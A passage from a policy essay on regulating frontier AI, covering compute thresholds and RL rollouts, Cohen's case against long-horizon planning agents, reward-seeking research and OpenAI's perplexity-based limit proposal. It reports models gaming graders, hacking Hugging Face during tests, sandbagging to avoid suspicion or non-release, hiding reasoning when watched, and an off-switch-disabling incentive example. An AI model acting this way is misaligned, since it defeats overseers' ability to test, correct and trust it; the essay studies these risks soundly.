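Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new AI laws assumed pre-training was the main source of progress, an assumption that was already weakening. Caputo uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the most that developers can achieve by scaling pre-training alone. He argued that if progress came from other methods, more companies could reach the forefront and existing thresholds would miss them. He doubted that the EU's phrase about computation "used for training" could cover reasoning models unless regulators interpreted it quite broadly.

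Regulators have since broadened what developers should count. In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the general rule that developers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities in the total they compare with the 10²⁵ threshold. In an example close to the rollout problem, a developer that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10 should count the computation used to generate all 100.

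The passage on what to count does not mention rollouts, but a discarded rollout is hard to distinguish from a discarded sample. If rollouts count, the run in the example adds 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Developers may leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of reward models. The list of exclusions does not mention the compute used to score rollouts with a reward model. If a reward model as large as the main one scored every rollout, it would add another 2 × 10²² FLOP. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

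California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its compute total but does not specify whether that includes rollouts. The natural reading is that it does, because reinforcement learning requires them, but a company near the threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and lists reinforcement learning and repeated self-play among the examples. The definition leaves out rollouts. An inspector could treat the whole cycle of rollouts and updates as one process, while a developer could argue that optimisation starts only with the update, so generating text does not count. The treaty would need a sentence to settle this, because the run in the example needs approval under only one of these readings.

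| Rule | Includes reinforcement learning? | Includes discarded rollouts? | Later training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Yes | Probably, by analogy with synthetic data | New duties for another company if it uses more than a third of the original compute |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, by name | Not stated, but probably | Added to the original total |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, by name | Not stated | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP |

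Caputo's other concern, that many more companies could build advanced models, is harder to address with a definition. The developers of *Thomson* avoided the most expensive stage by starting from an open-weight model, to which they added their own pre-training data, preference training and reinforcement learning. They report that their model performed, on average, close to the strongest proprietary model they tested, though it was clearly weaker at coding.

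### Training a model that someone else built

When a company modifies another developer's model, regulators have to decide whether the result is a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and data, but it also takes on the safety duties if the original model posed systemic risk.

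The Commission expected few modifications to cross this line in 2025. A modification on the scale of Cursor's would easily cross it if the base model came from another company. Whether smaller projects cross it may again depend on whether rollouts are counted. Suppose a model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and another company then carries out reinforcement learning ten times larger than in the example. The modification uses 10 per cent of the original training compute if only updates are counted, and 43 per cent if all rollouts are included. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", which leaves more room to dispute whether rollouts count than the broader rule for the 10²⁵ threshold does.

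The threshold could also miss a series of smaller modifications. *Thomson*'s developers expect to build each new generation on their previous one, and argue that after a few rounds the original open model will matter little. If a regulator compared each round only with the version before it, four rounds that each added 30 per cent would nearly triple the total computation without any of them crossing the threshold.

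MIRI's draft treaty limits the training of new models to 10²⁴ FLOP, but dozens of existing models already exceed that. Developers have published the weights of many of them, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so further training can start from these more powerful models. Governments could not realistically stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications. The draft therefore limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model.

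DeepSeek-R1 shows why a lower limit makes sense. If post-training took 20 per cent of its 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that stage used about 8 × 10²³, which is below the limit for a new model but eight times the limit for modifying an existing one. Without the separate limit, a developer could legally have turned an existing base model into a similar reasoning model. Legality also depends on whether rollouts count. Reinforcement learning ten times larger than in the example would use 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP in all, which is over the limit, but only 6 × 10²² of that is for updates, which would be legal if rollouts were excluded.

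The lower limit is harder to enforce, because sixteen H100s outside a monitored site could reach it in 73 days, compared with two years for the higher limit. The treaty's cap on memory gives some protection, because a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would not fit on such a cluster, but many smaller open models would.

A technical alternative would be to release models that nobody can usefully train further. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list this among ways to restrict post-training but give it their lowest rating for technical readiness. Even if researchers found a way to do this, it would protect only future releases, because people already have copies of existing models.

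## Whether reinforcement learning should be restricted as such

The EU, California and MIRI's draft treaty all count the compute used for reinforcement learning towards a total in which every FLOP counts equally. Some researchers think the method needs a stricter rule of its own, because a system that learns to maximise reward may have reason to resist the people who control the reward. No government has banned reinforcement learning, and no major proposal of 2025 or 2026 would.

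The main statement of the case is *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science* whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It defines "long-term planning agents" as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen, the lead author, told the Center for AI Policy in a 2024 interview that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the central example in current research. The rule would also cover any other method that produced such a planner.

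### From maximising reward to resisting control

A developer rewards a system for doing a task, but the reward depends on the process that delivers it. A capable enough system could get more reward by taking over that process than by doing the task. People might withhold the reward or switch the system off, so Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced system would have a strong incentive to prevent them from intervening if it could.

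A longer horizon strengthens this incentive. Suppose a system earns one point a day, faces a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off immediately, and could disable the switch by giving up ten days' work. If only the next five days count, the risk lowers its expected score by a quarter of a point (0.05 × 5), so it does better to leave the switch alone. If the next 1,000 days count, the risk lowers its expected score by 50 points, which is more than the ten points it would lose by disabling the switch.

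The full argument assumes a very capable system. Cohen said in the interview that it must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must be unable to rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would be worthwhile, and able to test this without giving up much. It must also have some way to take over human infrastructure. Cohen says some long-term planners could be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control and would choose not to.

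The article therefore proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The proposal includes mandatory reporting and production controls. Regulators would treat a system as "dangerously capable" if its developer used enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities, so they would not have to prove that it did. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) points out that training compute is the only specific measure the article suggests for deciding this. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects even a very good imitation to act roughly as a person would. He would also relax the ban once researchers could show that a particular design was safe.

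### Whether models learn to pursue reward

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a model that pursues reward. A model trained on programming tasks might become good at programming, or it might learn to work out what its grader will accept. The model behaves the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how reward-seeking a model is. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that favoured one behaviour and users or developers who favoured another. The documents for the second copy swapped these preferences. The more the copies' behaviour followed the grader's supposed preferences, the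 more reward-seeking the model was. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but had to break the promise to complete a coding task. An early version broke it 40 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent after reading that it rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed little.

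These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader wants. They don't show how o3 behaves after safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Learning to cheat on tests made this tendency much stronger in the open model gpt-oss-120b. The version that had learned to cheat shifted towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

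*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to study why such traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits a change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures behind it. The researchers checked the framework against several models and training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader checks helps in almost every environment, unlike a trick that solves only one kind of puzzle.

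A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If training makes each attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the equation reduces to:

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose 50 of 100 attempts contain comments that reassure the grader. Of these, 30 succeed, as do 20 of the other 50. Each success scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and the covariance between reward and the presence of reassuring comments is 0.05. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives 0.1, so the share of attempts with such comments rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The study found the same pattern in a simple simulation, where traits became more common if they were associated with high reward and less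 common if they were associated with low reward.

*Physics of RL* shows in a toy model that reward-seeking can start out rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes. This is a hypothesis about real models, but whether it holds matters because developers are buying thousands of new training environments.

Another finding suggests that the problem is less general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that reward-seeking depends on how a developer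 uses the method.

Anthropic tested how far bad habits learned in training spread to other situations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to complete honestly. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", also cheated and hacked in other graded tasks. Outside such tasks it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It stopped refusing when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The finding is reassuring about ordinary conversation, but less so about long agent tasks, which are much more like the training environments.

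### Long horizons and unreliable tests

There is less evidence that reward-seeking models will resist control. Breaking a promise to please a grader is very different from seizing the grader. OpenAI's agents came closer to that when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist regards such hacking as a response to a specific benchmark and doubts that it carries over to tasks where it would not help. On this reading, the agents crossed a security barrier to get a better score, which is worrying, but not to avoid being switched off.

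Current training also has a limited horizon, because nothing that happens after a rollout ends affects its score. Horizons are growing as developers train on longer agent tasks, but they are still far shorter than the years it would take a system to benefit from a takeover. Cohen has himself proposed a reinforcement learning system that is meant to be safe because its horizon is limited. It would work with one person in a sealed room, and its reward would end before the door opened, so it would gain nothing by influencing the outside world. He concedes that the delay would make it inconvenient for some commercial uses. If the design works, a rule should restrict only reinforcement learning with long horizons.

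Cohen's case against relying on tests has more support. A test that gives a system a real chance to escape is dangerous, and a fake chance works only until a system recognises that it is fake. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

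The experiment partly answers the objection, because it changes what a model believes instead of putting it in a staged scenario that it might recognize as fake. But outsiders could repeat it only if they could train copies of the model, preferably from several points in the training run. It also measures only one tendency in particular settings, so it cannot establish that a model is safe.

### Five ways to write the rule

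A government that accepted some or all of this argument could write several rules. The table applies the five tests for a control point to each.

| Rule | Can an outsider observe it? | Can it be measured in advance? | Does it track the risk? | Ways round it | Harmless activity it hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on capable long-term planners | Only with access to the training code | Yes, from the planned compute and tasks | Closely, if Cohen's argument is right | Training by another name | Coding and research agents |
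| Cap on reinforcement learning compute | Partly, because rollouts resemble customer use | Roughly | Weakly | More pre-training | Large safety-training runs |
| Limit on task length or autonomy | Yes, if the company hosting the model keeps records | The limit, but not whether users will obey it | Fairly well | Splitting one task into several | Long routine jobs |
| List of permitted techniques | Only by reading the code | Yes | Only as well as the list does | Runs too small for inspection | New but safe methods |
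| Disclosure of environments and rewards | Only if the developer opens its records | Largely, since environments exist before the run | Well, but it limits nothing | Selective disclosure | Very little, though it exposes trade secrets |

A ban needs a threshold for "sufficiently capable", and Cohen was unsure where to set it. In the interview he suggested exempting systems below a compute limit somewhere between 10 to the "20 something" and 10 to the "30 something". On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A threshold of 10³⁰ would therefore exempt all of them, while 10²⁴ would probably subject most of them to the ban.

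A cap on reinforcement learning compute would spare regulators from defining a planner, but they would still have to decide whether rollouts count. The cap would probably reduce capability a great deal. Kaplan compared OpenAI models using log-perplexity after pre-training and Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same log-perplexity, 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5, with much more pre-training, had a better log-perplexity of 0.876 and scored 137. Extra pre-training was a poor substitute for reinforcement learning here. However, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found in small-model experiments that moderate shifts between the two made little difference.

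Kaplan also warned that limiting pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty environments can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the intended task. The cap's main weakness is that it would not distinguish runs that reward honesty from runs that reward hacking.

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, prefers to limit how many actions an agent may take on its own, regardless of how its developer trained it. A developer knows the possible actions in advance and can log each one the agent takes, whereas nobody can fully observe the agent's effects on the world. In the simplest version, if experience shows that every sequence of up to 99 actions carries very low risk, a regulator can allow 100. Osogami rejects a limit on inference compute partly because an agent can store its results for a later run, which makes it unclear where one run ends.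 His own rule has a similar problem, because an agent limited to 100 actions could leave notes for a successor, and 50 such agents in a row could take 5,000 actions. A single action could also start a program that does thousands of things.

Extending the limit step by step is safe only if behaviour on short tasks predicts behaviour on slightly longer ones. Osogami himself warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a set date. Boddy and Joseph propose instead to measure agency from a model's internal representations and set hard ceilings on it (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). That might reveal a tendency that doesn't show in the model's behaviour, but it requires access to the weights and can only be done once the model is finished.

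The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to regulating methods, because inspectors would check monitored runs against a list of approved techniques. A new method would stay forbidden until someone approved it, which puts the burden on the developer. Whoever drew up the list would still have to decide whether to include reinforcement learning. Leaving it off would ban it in runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP but not in smaller ones, which nobody would inspect.

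The list could allow reinforcement learning only with safeguards, but one common safeguard may be too weak. Developers often penalise a model for differing too much from a base model that only predicts text. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this penalty can fail to control an advanced agent when the base model predicts how a trusted person or system would act. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure.

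Unlike the limits on quantity, disclosure would let auditors examine what a developer rewards. They could look for impossible tasks and graders that a model can fool. According to Astral Codex Ten's interpretation of his view, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman thinks models learn different habits from automated graders, which they can hack, and from looser written criteria, where they can only flatter or mislead. If so, auditors should start with automated graders.

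A pilot at OpenAI shows how difficult disclosure is without legal force. In November 2026 the company agreed to let six Apollo staff work inside it for four months. Their work included checking whether training had encouraged models to work secretly against their developers' intentions. By early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the evaluation to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, as well as transcripts and staff, and could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. A legal duty would have to specify what an auditor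 may see, including earlier versions of the model if the auditor is to repeat an experiment like the one on o3.

### The case against singling out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is hard to separate from other kinds of training. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 4 of 16 attempts. A developer using reinforcement learning could train on all 16, weighted by their scores. The developer could also delete the 12 wrong answers and fine-tune the model on the other four, as if a person had written them. Repeating this second method also reinforces whatever scores well. A narrow legal definition would miss it, but one that covered all training on scored output would include a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning.

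A developer could also pass on what an agent learned through reinforcement learning by training a new model on the agent's outputs (distillation), without giving the new model any rewards. Cohen's exemption is for systems that imitate people, but software that predicts a person's text works in the same way as software that predicts an agent's, so an inspector would have to trace where the training data came from. Cohen also accepts that a model that imitates people might have hidden abilities well beyond theirs, which later training could redirect towards another goal.

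Banning reinforcement learning could make models less safe as well as less capable. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic conversations about subjects such as health and law. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone improved results in other fields, and harmful fine-tuning eroded the good behaviour less. Hacker Opus and this model both came out of reinforcement learning, but they differed because their developers rewarded different behaviour. Engineers also use reinforcement learning to teach robots to walk and grasp objects, which has little to do with escaping human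 control.

Supporters of a restriction can meet several of these objections by narrowing it. Most robot controllers need far less compute than a frontier language model, and training for honesty can use short conversations, so a rule that covered only long tasks above a high compute threshold would exempt both. A regulator could define the restricted method by whether the developer selects outputs for their score, whatever engineers call it. Distillation needs an existing agent to copy, so if a ban stopped anyone from building a more dangerous agent, developers could copy only today's agents.

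The narrower rule would still forbid much of what companies now want to build, since agents are most useful for long coding and research tasks. The experiments so far don't justify such a ban on their own. They show that some models learn to serve their graders, and that the choice of environments affects how badly they behave, which is a good reason to make developers disclose those environments. The case for a ban depends on Cohen's claim that a much more capable system would use a long horizon to resist control, and that nobody would find this out safely in time. Cohen accepts that his rule would stop some harmless systems. He hopes research will reduce their number, but he doubts that anyone can draw a very tight boundary around the dangerous ones and thinks it would be too dangerous for governments to wait for one.

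## Limits on what a model can do

A capability threshold imposes a duty or prohibition once a model shows a set level of ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. This requires measuring what the model can do, while Cohen's rule would forbid a type of system before anyone had measured what it could do. Capability thresholds are attractive because they target the danger itself, whereas compute thresholds rely on a proxy. If two models took the same compute to train and only one can help design a pathogen, a capability threshold can stop that one and leave the other alone.

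In their expert survey, Schuett and colleagues defined the term more narrowly, pairing each level of ability with the safeguards that would make it acceptable for a developer to continue. They used "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The experts generally wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, and they worried that companies would underestimate risks to stay below the thresholds. Most agreed that a company should announce publicly when a model crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

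### How a company's threshold works

Several AI companies have adopted capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if their models become dangerous. Each company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and adds matching safeguards when a model reaches the threshold. The company promises to wait if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic sorts its models into AI safety levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, called Critical, requires safeguards during development, because a model that capable could do harm before its release.

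OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company temporarily slowed the scaling of its models after finding preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's models had also recently hacked Hugging Face. During the slowdown, the company strengthened monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Rodriguez says it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. OpenAI now rates Astra as Critical.

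The threshold led to costly safety work, but it did not give anyone outside OpenAI a veto. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. She objects that each company sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. OpenAI has said in its framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

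Sen. Bernie Sanders' office made a similar complaint on 3 September 2026. It quoted promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models if safeguards fell behind. It said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. OpenAI's pause that month was at least one such step, though it was short and voluntary.

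A regulator could take over the grading, but it would still have to decide where to set the limits. Some limits are fairly clear, such as Rodriguez's example of whether a model can find unknown security flaws in software that billions of people use, which Astra can do. It is harder to decide whether a model should count as over the limit when it can help someone break into one company's network, or only when it can take down a power grid unaided.

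### Predicting an ability before training ends

The main difficulty is that a developer learns what a model can do only by training it, and by then someone could steal it. Developers can partly address this by forecasting the model's abilities from smaller training runs and by testing it during training.

Developers can forecast a model's prediction error well. Suppose training runs of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP reach errors of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82. The second improvement (0.08) is four-fifths of the first (0.10). If each further improvement is also four-fifths of the one before, the developer can expect an error of about 0.76 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 0.70 at 10²⁶, before paying for either run.

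The forecast does not show what a model with an error of 0.70 will be able to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level of error. OpenAI still treats this as a research problem. A job notice for its Pretraining Safety team lists finding safety-relevant behaviours as they first emerge and evaluating risk "without waiting for full-scale training runs".

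Testing during training gives more direct evidence. OpenAI's first framework, a 2023 draft, called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, which would mean about three rounds between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Testers would first fine-tune the model for the dangerous ability, because a partly trained model has not yet had the reinforcement learning that may bring the ability out, and a test without fine-tuning could badly underestimate the finished model. An ability that appears abruptly could still emerge between two rounds. The tests also carry some risk, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while being tested.

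Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think these methods are too weak to support a law. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, they argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's potential dangers. Companies would then carry on dangerously with official approval. Rodriguez shares much of this worry but sees an advantage over a fixed speed limit, because the delay lasts only as long as the safety problem does, and a company that can show its model is safe loses almost no time.

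### Models that recognise tests

A capability threshold also depends on the model doing its best in the test and behaving there as it would elsewhere. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), it wrote down much less of its reasoning. Researchers have also caught models deliberately doing badly after working out that a high score would prevent their release.

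A model can look safer than it is if it recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. Testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent if it recognises half of the tests, and 0.1 per cent if it recognises 95 per cent of them. Testers who knew the recognition rate could correct for it, but only if the model recognised dangerous scenarios no more often than ordinary ones. The dangerous ones may well be easier to recognise, because testers have to stage them.

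Tests of ability are less vulnerable than tests of behaviour to a model recognising that it is being tested. A model cannot break into a network in a test unless it is able to, so a high score is strong evidence of a dangerous ability whether or not the model knew about the test. A low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the model might have held back or the testers might have used it badly. A rule that lets a developer proceed after a low score therefore relies on weaker evidence than a rule that requires safeguards after a high one.

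### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a threshold based on a much simpler measurement: how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Its paper *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by this score and agree on limits tied to it. As a first step, OpenAI published figures for its own models going back to GPT-3.5, which competitors could use to judge its progress.

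The score is the model's log-perplexity, or average error per token on text it did not train on. For a text of *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the errors are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and their average is 0.84. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average, about 2.3, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

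The table gives OpenAI's main figures. The third column converts each score into a typical (geometric average) probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
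| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

These small differences add up over a long text. A model at 0.76 gives a typical 1,000-token file about 10¹⁰⁰ times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began solving them in quick succession. Pachocki thinks a similar jump could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027, with AI finding simple improvements that people have missed. He does not expect monitoring and alignment to improve fast enough to keep up. In the 0.68 to 0.70 window, he expects models to gain new abilities that perhaps nobody is testing for and to get better at recognising tests.

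Pachocki therefore proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would agree beforehand on a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought. Once they reached it, they could continue to the next limit, which would have its own milestone. In an accompanying statement, OpenAI describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" and says that the first milestone should concern how well people can monitor the models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit and no date, so for now the proposal is a method for setting a limit.

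### Why it may work better than a compute cap

A perplexity limit would account for much of the algorithmic progress that weakens a compute cap over time. Suppose a company trains two models a year apart, each with 10²⁵ FLOP, and its methods become three times as efficient in between. Under a compute cap, the two models count the same. But the second should predict about as well as a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the old methods, so its log-perplexity will be lower, and a perplexity limit would reflect the difference. A researcher who posts as Tenobrus and works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made this argument in a comment quoted by the AI newsletter thezvi. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

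A developer can also forecast log-perplexity from small runs and measure it throughout a large one, so if a run approached the limit faster than expected, the developer could stop before crossing it. Developers can forecast and track total compute in the same way, but not the results of most tests of dangerous abilities. A base model fresh from pre-training has had little chance to learn to please a grader, so deliberate underperformance is probably less of a concern.

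### Objections to perplexity

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens in different ways, and log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose a 4,000-byte file becomes 1,000 tokens for one model and 800 for another, and both give the whole file the same probability, with a total error of 800. The first model scores 0.80 and the second 1.00, although they predict the file equally well. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes removes this difference. The result is usually converted to bits, which gives both models a score of 0.29 bits per byte.

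Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested using bits per byte to compare laboratories. Microsoft has made one direct comparison with OpenAI, which was possible because Microsoft's MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Changing the unit still leaves open which text to use. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times. A model trained on a lot of similar code would do much better on it than one trained mainly on novels, whatever their other abilities. Pachocki himself says code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on.

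The larger gap is that a limit based on perplexity misses capability added after pre-training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning adds a great deal of capability without lowering a model's perplexity. The newsletter thezvi notes that OpenAI's base models improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress came from post-training and reasoning. A compute rule that counted only pre-training would also have missed that progress. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it.

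Pre-training has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the proposal is more relevant now than it would have been in 2025. But a limit on perplexity alone would encourage developers to move their effort back into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's answer is to combine perplexity with other evaluations, which brings back the problems of capability tests.

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the test text is private. If OpenAI published it, developers could train on it, and the scores would no longer measure how well models predict unseen text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of measurement. The newsletter calls this doubtful but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having used little test data. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers wondered whether the company had corrected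 for this. An independent body could hold a secret set of texts and run each company's base model on them, if the companies gave it access.

That body would also have to watch for companies trying to score badly. Companies normally want a low log-perplexity, but a company close to a limit would want to stay above it. It could leave much of its programming data out of pre-training and add it after the official measurement. The base model would look weaker on code, but the finished model might lose little of its ability. To catch this, an auditor would need to see the training data for both stages.

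It is also unclear how much the score explains. Log-perplexity fell while many other things improved, so the model that solved open mathematical problems may have succeeded partly because of better post-training. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also pointed out that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate.

Pachocki raises another difficulty in setting successive limits. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 per cent of the remaining avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 55 per cent. Evenly spaced limits might therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

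### Benchmark indices

A composite index combines the results of many tests into one score. It can include everything that training adds, because it measures the finished model.

Combining tests also lets researchers compare models over a longer period than a single test allows. Models soon score close to 100 per cent on a benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR dealt with this in 2025 by putting three sets of tasks on one scale, based on how long each task takes a human expert. One set had 66 small steps in software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, while another had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR could then plot six years of models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a single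 graph.

A regulator could set a limit on such a scale, for example at tasks that take an expert a month. It would first have to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count, and a company could dispute every choice. An average can also hide a gain in the ability the regulator is worried about. If an index gives equal weight to ten fields, a model that improves by 50 points in hacking and falls by 5 in each of the others gains only half a point overall.

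The table compares an index with the other measures.

| Measure | Available before training ends? | Counts more efficient pre-training? | Counts gains from post-training? | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | No | Only the compute used | Weak |
| Log-perplexity | Yes, by forecast and during the run | Yes | No | Indirect |
| Benchmark index | Only for partly trained versions | Yes | Yes | Closer, but an average |
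| Test of one dangerous ability | Only for partly trained versions | Yes | Yes | Direct, for that ability |

Perplexity has an advantage over an index as the basis for a limit meant to stop a training run in time, but it adds very little to a good set of tests for deciding what a company may do with a finished model.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

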